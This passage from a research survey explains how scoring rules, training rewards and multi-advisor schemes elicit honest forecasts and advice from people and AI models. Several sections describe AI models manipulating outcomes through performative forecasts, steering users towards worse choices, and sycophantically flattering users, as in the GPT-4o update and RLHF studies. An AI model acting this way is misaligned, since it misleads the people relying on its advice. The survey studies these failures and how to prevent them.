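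*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) adapts these rewards to one kind of professional advice, medical diagnosis. It uses the logarithmic score to train a system's confidence in its diagnoses. On its own, that score would reward the system for giving a diagnosis that was certain to be wrong, provided it reported very low confidence, so the training alternates it with phases that teach correct diagnosis directly. The paper tests the system on only four abdominal diseases.

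*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for listing several possible answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia at 30%. Lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer at a time. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

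### Whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar subjects

Calibration learned in training partly carries over to unfamiliar subjects. In Damani's experiments, training for correctness alone made the model's calibration on these subjects worse than before training, while a reward that combined correctness with a scoring rule roughly halved the original calibration error. The model's confidence was still off by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, with the total well above 100%.

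*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) reported similar results for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After training on maths, the model's calibration error on other subjects was 0.48 with the correctness-only reward, 0.22 with Damani's, and 0.17 with Lee and Lee's own method. Their method has the model state a second confidence in its reasoning and adds two penalties: one for a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and one for confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

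These penalties also make models state less confidence than they should. If both penalties have a weight of one, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so some of the improvement could come from lowering confidence across the board rather than from better judgement about particular answers. Lee and Lee also found that Damani's reward can reduce accuracy more than the original experiments suggested. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 52% of maths questions right when trained with Damani's reward and 59% when trained with the correctness-only reward.

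### Learning from events that have already happened

Much advice is about the future, so it has no known answer to be scored against, as an exam question does. Developers could train a model on forecasts by waiting for each event, but it is quicker to use questions whose outcomes are already known. They give the model only information that was available before the outcome, then score its forecast at once. One of Turtel's questions asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to, or suspension of, its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model received news published up to 15 January, and separate software determined the outcome from later articles.

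The method works only if the training data contains no hint of the outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Many of the draft questions revealed their own answers. Training on them without removing these clues made the model forecast worse, possibly because it learned to look for clues that real questions don't contain.

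Chandak and colleagues started with a reward equivalent to Damani's and found that it discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, probably because small improvements on those questions add little reward. With an expected reward of p², where p is the chance of a right answer, raising p from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01, whereas a plain reward for accuracy would add 0.05. The researchers added a separate reward for accuracy, and the combination worked better than either part alone. The resulting model has 8 billion parameters and matched much larger commercial models on questions about events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting.

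Other groups have found similar gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The model then outperformed one seven times its size.

In a later paper co-written with Philip Tetlock, Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules. They used each rule to train a separate copy of one larger model on the same 7,076 questions, then tested the copies on 965 others. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the five trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Training with Brier's rule gave the best Brier score, while the logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.110 before training. The differences between the best rules are small,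 and most are based on a single training run per rule. The weakest rule concentrates on probabilities near 50%, which makes it a poor fit for questions where the answer is usually no.

The work described so far rewards the model for how well it uses the evidence it has. With the homeowner's inspector, the harder problem was getting him to gather evidence by climbing onto the roof. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, train the model to gather evidence too, by letting it search the web, read pages and look up financial data before each forecast, with filters to block anything published after the cutoff. Training therefore also makes the model more likely to run searches that lead to better forecasts. The researchers trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On 265 test questions, where lower scores are better,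 it scored 0.254 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That difference is too small to mean much, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events whose outcomes are not yet known. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

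By July 2026, the gap in accuracy between the top AI systems and superforecasters had closed to within the margin of error, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

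Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it objects to claims of parity based on questions drawn from statistical series, such as economic data, where computers have an obvious advantage. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 in April (higher is better), but Cassi's system had overtaken them by July. The company's other objection, in *Not So Fast*, has held up better. It is that the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. The institute accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

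ForecastBench's market questions also allow a comparison with crowds. Forecasters see the current market price, so anyone can do reasonably well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August and found that none reliably beat the price they had been given, after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. A test this strict could miss a small real advantage, but the benchmark gives little evidence that either people or machines can improve much on the market price.

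Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving bots and its professional forecasters the same questions in the same season and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the ten best bots finished almost level with a team of ten professionals. In the table, zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

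| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual people still forecast better than the bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in the summer four did. Choosing the bots well also matters, because a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the same site. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

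These results are poor evidence for training with scoring rules, because many of the leading systems rely on other methods. Metaculus describes its spring winner, GreeneiBot2, as a program that runs several news searches at once, passes the results to commercial models such as GPT-5, and combines forecasts from repeated runs. Its maker had a stake in the scores, competing with others for $50,000 in prizes, but the models got only a prompt. In the prompt for its in-house bots, Metaculus begins by telling the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The results also don't show how well the specially trained models would do against these systems. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has yet tested Chandak's model in expert tournaments or with real money.

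### Advice that training cannot score

Each of these methods needs a question whose answer somebody can check, such as whether a roof will leak before April. Whether to replace the roof before selling the house depends partly on how much the homeowner minds the disruption, so no record of past events contains the right answer. Developers can ask users or other models to rate such advice, but that rewards the model for pleasing the rater, a problem discussed in a later section. Even when an answer can be checked, developers can use it for training only if they learn the outcome, and homeowners seldom return to tell a chatbot that the roof didn't leak.

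Training is also limited by how long outcomes take to arrive. Turtel's questions resolved within 7 to 90 days, while someone choosing between a slate roof and an asphalt one wants to know how each will look in thirty years. Developers could use old records of how well roofs have lasted, but those cover past materials and weather. Chandak and colleagues found that their training made a model's long-range predictions more consistent with one another, which is encouraging, but consistent predictions can still be wrong.

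The world also changes after training ends. If a new kind of shingle starts to fail early, an inspector on a scored fee loses money and has a reason to find out why. A finished model keeps giving the old estimate with the same confidence until somebody updates it or supplies newer information. *FutureWorld* (2026) shows that training can continue as events unfold. It trained a model to forecast open questions, scoring it as the answers arrived, and the forecasts improved over eight days of training. But the provider has to choose to continue training and pay for it, which it will do only if outdated advice hurts the company.

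## When the advice changes the decision or the outcome

A scoring rule keeps the inspector honest as long as his report doesn't change what the homeowner does. But people mostly ask for advice to help them choose. Suppose she can afford a patch or a coat of sealant, but not both. The inspector believes the patch has a 50% chance of stopping the leak and the sealant a 10% chance. She will buy whichever repair gets the better forecast. In spring she will pay him $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty on his forecast for that repair.

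If he reports both beliefs honestly, she buys the patch. His expected penalty is 0.25, so he expects $75. If he says the patch has no chance of working and reports the sealant truthfully, she buys the sealant. His expected penalty is then only 0.09, because a near-certain failure is easy to forecast, and he expects $91. Nobody tests his lie about the patch, because she doesn't buy it. He therefore expects to earn $16 more by steering her towards the worse repair, although the same formula rewards honesty when he makes a single forecast.

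### What a better fee can do

The homeowner's decision rule, her procedure for turning forecasts into a choice, always selects the same repair when given the same forecasts. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper for a decision rule like this. Suppose two inspectors agree about the patch but disagree about the sealant, and either one's honest report would lead the homeowner to buy the patch. She never learns how well the sealant would have worked, so no fee can reward the inspector who was right about it. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the result to a wider class of rules.

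She might settle for buying the better repair and getting an honest forecast for that one. Othman and Sandholm found a fee that achieves this, and in her case it amounts to adding a $100 bonus if the repair works. With the bonus, the inspector expects to earn $125 by being honest and $101 by telling the lie. Damani and colleagues use a training reward of the same form, one point for success minus the Brier penalty.

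The bonus works because it reveals to the inspector which outcome the principal wants. With more than two outcomes, Chen and Kash's version needs a number for how much she values each one. Choosing those numbers is easy when the goal is a dry ceiling, but hard for a patient weighing survival against pain. Hudson (2024) stresses in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this problem is unavoidable with a single advisor. If the fee treats all outcomes alike, as Brier's rule does, it cannot guarantee that a principal who always chooses the action with the forecast she likes best will choose the best action.

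A principal who can put a value on every outcome may not need forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that she can ask for a recommendation instead and tie the advisor's pay to how well things turn out. This works for a broad class of preferences, including wanting the highest expected value. But she then learns only which repair to buy, and she would also need to know how likely it is to work before deciding whether to move the piano.

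The bonus also stops working if several advisors trade in a market. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, and each earns the amount by which their forecast's score beats the previous one. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market's forecast is an 80% chance of success for option 1 and 30% for option 2, but the last trader knows that the true figures are 80% and 75%. If she corrects option 2 to 75%, the principal still takes option 1, so her correction is never scored and she earns nothing. If she reports 81%, the principal takes option 2, which is slightly worse, and she profits because 81% is much closer to 75% than 30% was.

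### Choosing at random to keep forecasts honest

Chen and Kash's remedy is for the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen. A strictly proper scoring rule then always exists, and Chen and colleagues give a simple way to construct one that also works in markets. The principal scores the forecast for the action she took and divides the score by the probability she had given that action.

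Suppose the homeowner buys the repair with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other one otherwise. If the inspector is honest, he expects

0.9 × ($75 / 0.9) + 0.1 × ($91 / 0.1) = $166

The probabilities cancel, so he expects the same as if she tried both repairs and paid him for each. If he claims the patch has no chance, his expected score for the patch falls from $75 to $50, and the total falls to $141 whichever repair she favours. Chen and colleagues compare her to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be picked.

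The drawback is that she buys the worse repair one time in ten. She could cut this to one time in a thousand, but the fee on that rare occasion could then reach $100,000. Her average bill would stay the same, but the inspector's only reason to be honest about the unlikely repair would be a payment he will almost certainly never receive. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that moves the risk from the organiser of a decision market to a third party. A developer who trains a model this way has to find enough data instead, since, as Hudson notes, very small probabilities require very large numbers of training examples.

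In medicine, choosing some treatments at random to keep the advisor honest is unacceptable even when money is no obstacle. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, but only while doctors are unsure which is better. Here the doctor would have to keep giving some patients a treatment that a trusted advisor had called worse. Few doctors would do it, and an advisor who expects the doctor to back out has no reason to be honest about the treatment the doctor will never use.

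### Advisors who care about the decision

So far the inspector has cared only about his fee. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an advisor who also wants a particular decision. A mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and she asks the local weather forecaster about rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. The mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, so she can score the forecast either way.

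Suppose that she rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, that the kickback is worth $20, and that the fee is $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. Even a forecaster who is certain that the day will be dry gains by reporting 40%, which lowers the fee by $16 but brings in the $20 kickback.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule under which the mayor pays the forecaster an extra $20 whenever the forecast sends the ceremony to the park. The forecaster then gains $20 at either venue and can earn more only by being accurate. In general, such a rule keeps the advisor honest exactly when the payment and the advisor's own benefit from the decision add up to a proper scoring rule. The mayor could save money by instead deducting $20 when she rents the hall, but the forecaster might then refuse to take part.

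The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. If it is really $21, the forecaster still has a $1 interest in her decision and will lie when his true belief is less than ten points below her threshold, since a ten-point lie costs him $1. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and suggests bending the scoring curve most sharply near the thresholds where the decision changes. A traveller who consults a sponsored booking assistant is in a worse position than the mayor, because the commission is secret and the compensation would have to go to the travel company.

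### Forecasts that change the event

Advice can also change the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true chance of a run becomes f(p). A forecast counts as honest if it is still right once people have read it, so that f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f, and the example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

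An AI that optimizes only its Brier score will announce that a run is certain instead of publishing any of these forecasts. With the same f, that announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%.

Proper scoring rules fail here because a small lie costs very little, as the eight-cent misreport in the Pittsburgh experiment showed, while its effect on the event grows in direct proportion to the lie. Take the curve G from the section on scoring rules, which gives an honest forecaster's average score. A forecaster who reports r now expects G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r). Setting the derivative to zero gives the error in the best-paid report, unless that report is 0% or 100%:

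r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

The error equals the forecaster's influence, f′, times the slope of the curve divided by its curvature. Under Brier's rule, the slope divided by the curvature is r − 0.5, so the forecaster exaggerates by pushing the forecast further from 50%. Suppose a published forecast of a 70% chance of high inflation would be exactly right, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The best-paid report is then about 77%, but publishing it raises the true chance to only about 71%.

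Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds this product, however many outcomes there are. They also show that, if readers' reactions vary smoothly and somewhat randomly, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from it unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the two was 0.10.

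With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. Exponential curves do this, but they make the stakes very uneven. To keep the inflation forecaster's error to one point, she would need a curve like e²⁰ᵖ, which penalizes a small mistake about 3,000 times more heavily at 90% than at 50%. Every rule that achieves such accuracy has a similar fault. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and that a model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, the principal can't make the error arbitrarily small, because under any proper rule some pattern of influence produces an error at least roughly proportional to the strength of the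 influence.

Their alternative is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster makes a forecast, the principal holds fixed the outcome probabilities that result from it, and the forecaster finds the best forecast for those probabilities. They then repeat the process with the new forecast. In the inflation example, a starting forecast of 90% moves to 74%, then 70.8%, then 70.2%, and settles at 70%. Repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts can work the same way.

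The method removes the motive to manipulate but doesn't determine which honest forecast the AI gives. In the bank example, a process that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting the AI pick, because the choice then depends on an arbitrary starting point and serves no goal. But a bank run caused by an accurate forecast is still a disaster, so somebody has to decide whether to publish the forecast.

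### Paying a salary and auditing the forecast

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers punishing forecasters when an audit finds that they have misreported. The chance of failing the audit grows with the gap between the forecast and the probability the event would have had without the forecast. Adding such an audit to a proper scoring rule reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, however large the penalty, because both the audit and the score penalize small lies very lightly. With a penalty equal to the squared gap, the inflation forecaster reports 72.5% instead of 77%, and with ten times that penalty, about 70.4%.

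Chan proposes dropping the score and paying a flat fee. The forecaster can then affect only the result of the audit, and honesty is the best way to pass it. Many human professionals already work under roughly these terms, with a salary and a risk of investigation. Chan doubts that the idea extends to algorithms, because it is unclear how an audit would penalize one. But a developer could subtract a penalty from the algorithm's reward during training, so the larger difficulty is the audit itself. The auditor must have some independent idea of the right probability, and a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one.

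Publishing a forecast that is honest in Chan's sense can also make it wrong. In one of Chan's models, a confident election forecast makes the favourite's supporters stay at home. If the favourite would have had a 90% chance with no forecast, publishing 90% cuts the true chance to about 64%. A published forecast of about 78% would match the resulting chance. Chan's audit would punish the forecaster for publishing 78%, although that is the figure readers could rely on.

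### Setting two advisors against each other

If a forecast affects the outcome only through what the principal does, she can avoid the problem by asking what would happen under each action she might take. She then faces the homeowner's difficulty with the patch and the sealant. Hudson's solution is to consult at least two advisors and pay each their own score minus the average score of the others. The fees always add up to zero, apart from any fixed retainer.

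Suppose two inspectors both believe that the patch has a 50% chance of working and the sealant 10%. The homeowner buys whichever repair gets the highest forecast from either of them. If both claim that the patch is hopeless, she buys the sealant. Their scores are equal, so each earns nothing from the easy forecast that was worth $91 to a lone inspector. If one of them tells the truth about the patch, she buys the patch, and he scores $75 against his rival's $50. If both exaggerate the sealant's chance to 90%, one of them can gain by reporting 10% instead. She will still buy the sealant because of the other's forecast, and the honest inspector expects to score $64 more than his rival.

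Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no advisor can gain by changing their own report, the principal takes her preferred action and receives honest forecasts for it. She does not have to put a value on each outcome or take a worse action at random. Among fees that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to choose the right incentive by accident.

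The theorem assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities and care only about their fees. The principal must also act on the most favourable forecast even when the advisors disagree, which is hard to accept. If the advisors make honest mistakes, this rule favours any repair that one of them has overrated, although small mistakes lead at worst to a nearly optimal choice. With two advisors, a principal who maximises expected value can average their forecasts instead.

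Advisors still have no strict reason to be truthful about actions the principal certainly won't take. She can get honest forecasts for more actions by randomising among them and, unlike in Chen and Kash's scheme, she can leave out any action she considers unacceptable. A doctor could randomise between two treatments that look almost equally good and never use a dangerous one.

Collusion is a weaker threat than one might expect. Two inspectors who agree to lie cannot raise their combined fee, and either could profit by breaking the agreement. But lying together doesn't lower their combined fee either, so if they can enforce the agreement, even a small outside interest, such as both having friends among the roofers, is enough to make lying worthwhile.

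Identical copies of one AI model raise a different problem because they always tie. A model that expected its copy to repeat any lie would gain nothing by telling the truth. Developers can avoid this in training by choosing how to calculate each adjustment to the model. Hudson trained a model against a copy of itself but treated the copy's forecasts as fixed, so greater accuracy counted as an advantage even though the two always tied.

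The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and training deliberately rewarded models for any influence on the principal's choice. Without competition, a model became more accurate about whichever action the principal took but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the principal's results stopped improving early. Competition prevented this and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Manipulation fell faster and further when the competitors were two slightly different versions of a model, made by switching off random parts of the network, than when they were exact copies.

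Neither version can expose a mistake that both share. Hudson also leaves open how far the theory holds for advisors who know different things.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

All these schemes assume that the principal has asked about the right outcomes. A homeowner who asks only whether each repair will stop the leak won't hear that one repair traps moisture and rots the beams. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) looks for incentives that make advisors supply a short list of the outcomes that matter.

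In one example, a manager must decide whether to replace an old software system. She values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0.

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 5% | 20% |
| Expected value | 7.60 | 7.45 |

The old system is slightly better, and she can still tell this after merging the two kinds of success into one. But if she also merges the two kinds of failure and assumes they are equally likely, the new system appears better, at 7.75 to 7.40, because she can no longer see that most of the new system's failures are major.

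No reward can reliably make a single advisor choose the right list. Sometimes the shortest list is all the manager needs, so it has to earn the most. But if the shortest list always earns the most, the advisor can submit it even when it leaves out something vital, and the manager won't notice. Hudson and colleagues therefore add a second advisor, who may split any item on the first advisor's list into finer ones. The first advisor earns more for a shorter list, but if the extra detail changes the manager's decision, it loses more than it could earn by being brief. In equilibrium, the first advisor gives the shortest list that leads to a decision no further detail would change, and the second has nothing to add. In another version, the first advisor may reply with still more detail that changes the decision back. This produces the shortest list that leads to the decision the manager would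 make if she knew everything.

One model can fill both roles. In a simple test, a model learned to reveal just enough of a picture of a handwritten digit for a second model to recognise the digit. It revealed about 35 of the picture's 784 pixels on average, and the second model identified the digit correctly more than 98.5% of the time.

In a more practical experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose between two computer programs without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two but made the tests less useful. Prompts that explained the two-advisor game and asked Opus to maximise its score led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. No second advisor ever replied, so this result shows that the game is a good way to describe the task, but not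 that its penalties work. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the actual rewards. After training, six proposed fewer tests, and decision accuracy dropped significantly for only one of the eight.

### Models trained only on past events

Many of the AI forecasters described in the previous section learned from events that had already happened. A model's answer to a question about last year's tariffs cannot change those tariffs, so training rewards only accuracy. The usual results on proper scoring rules apply, and the model has no incentive during training to steer anyone.

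Hudson suggests two ways such a model could still become manipulative. It might learn to compare possible forecasts by the scores they would earn, and keep doing so after release, when its forecasts do affect events. Competition could also lead to manipulation, because a provider that keeps whichever version has the best live record will favour one that happens to nudge users towards predictable choices, even though no training step rewarded this. Both routes are conjectures, since Hudson's experiments built the incentive directly into training.

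Past data can also mislead a model that has no incentive to deceive. Repair records show how long patches lasted only on the roofs that people chose to patch. If roofers patch only sound roofs, the model will overrate patches for rotten ones. Dividing by the probability of each choice, as Chen and colleagues do, can correct this, but only if past choices were partly random, with known probabilities, as in a clinical trial.

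A model does not learn how readers will react to its forecasts from events that happened before it made any. In Chan's election, it would publish its actual estimate of 90% and be wrong. The provider can retrain it on what happened after people read its forecasts. If the provider treats those outcomes as given, the retraining tends towards forecasts that remain true once published. Live training of the kind *FutureWorld* demonstrated would be riskier if the public acted on the forecasts, because a forecast that made its own event more predictable would then receive a higher reward.

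## Grading advice when no outcome can settle it

The fees and training rewards described so far all depend on an outcome, such as whether the roof leaked. Suppose the homeowner asks instead whether to replace the roof now or wait two years. If she replaces it, she will never learn how long the old one would have lasted. If she waits and the roof fails, she may blame an advisor who correctly gave it a 90% chance of lasting, even though one in ten such roofs will fail. Advice about careers, medical treatment and family quarrels often has the same problems.

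Anyone who wants to pay or train an advisor for advice that no outcome can settle needs another way to grade it. The usual substitutes are the user's approval, agreement with other advisors, and the verdict of a judge or auditor.

### The user's approval

The easiest thing to measure is whether people like an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method rewards good advice only as far as people can recognise it.

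The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correcting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can magnify a mild preference for agreement. The paper's idealised version of training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

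Suppose a homeowner wrongly believes that moss has ruined her roof, and the model initially agrees with her in 20% of its answers. Raters prefer answers that agree with her to answers that correct her 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns that preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With β at 1, the trained model agrees with her 27% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees 65% of the time, although raters still prefer agreement only 60% of the time. If they had preferred correction, the same training would have made the model agree less.

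Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score sycophantic answers above corrections. They took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged an AI's first answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Approval therefore favoured correction on most questions, but an advisor rewarded for confirming about a third of its users' mistakes is still a poor one.

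Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when the model endorses a false belief, which requires a reliable way to detect such endorsements. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, because that person may hold the same false belief.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes probably combined to cause the problem, and the ratings probably made it worse. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so the company released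 it. The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had probably made the problem worse.

Raters don't always favour the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to analyse three large datasets of human comparisons. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, which recruited people in five countries to study their differing values, the figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.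 A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and questions more carefully.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Chatbots that remember their users may show a similar increase.

### How much sycophancy harms advice

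Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, so a provider that trained on their ratings would reward the more harmful advice.

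*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports the same conflict on everyday tasks. Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the model was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the versions, and rated the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. However, they did not rate the openly sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, so a provider may gain little approval by adding flattery.

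*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophantic advice can still be useful. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they decided without it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

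These results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. Flattering advice can be better than none and still worse than candid advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, much as the homeowner learned to subtract the inspector's margin. This discount is too small when a chatbot flatters more than users expect. A deliberately more sycophantic version did less to bring people together, though it didn't drive them apart, and participants found it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy, which suggests that commercial pressure is not steadily making the problem worse.

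### Paying advisors to predict one another

Suppose the homeowner hires two inspectors to examine the roof separately, and nobody will ever open it up to see who was right. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each inspector according to how well his report predicts the other's. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the steps. Each inspector reports what he saw, the homeowner converts that report into a forecast of what the other will say, and a proper scoring rule grades the forecast against the other's actual report.

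For example, suppose each inspector finds rot in a third of roofs. When one finds rot, the other does too 80% of the time, and when one finds none, the other finds rot 10% of the time. The homeowner treats a report of "rot" as a forecast that the other inspector has an 80% chance of saying "rot", and a report of "sound" as a forecast that the chance is 10%. She pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty.

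| | The other says "rot" | The other says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| He says "rot" | $96 | $36 |
| He says "sound" | $19 | $99 |

If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who finds rot expects $84 for reporting "rot" and $35 for reporting "sound". One who finds no rot expects $91 for reporting "sound" and $42 for reporting "rot". Each therefore expects to earn more by being honest if the other is, and the homeowner never needs to know the true state of the roof.

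But if both inspectors always say "sound", each earns $99 and can skip the climb, while honesty earns an average of about $89. This is also an equilibrium, although the homeowner learns nothing from it. Always saying "rot" is another, and pays $96.

Advisors can also drift towards this result without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers advisors who see many degrees of quality but can report only "high" or "low", and who are paid only for agreeing. If others are more likely to report "low", an advisor with a borderline case gains by reporting "low" too. This makes "low" even more common, and the standard for "high" keeps rising until everyone reports "low".

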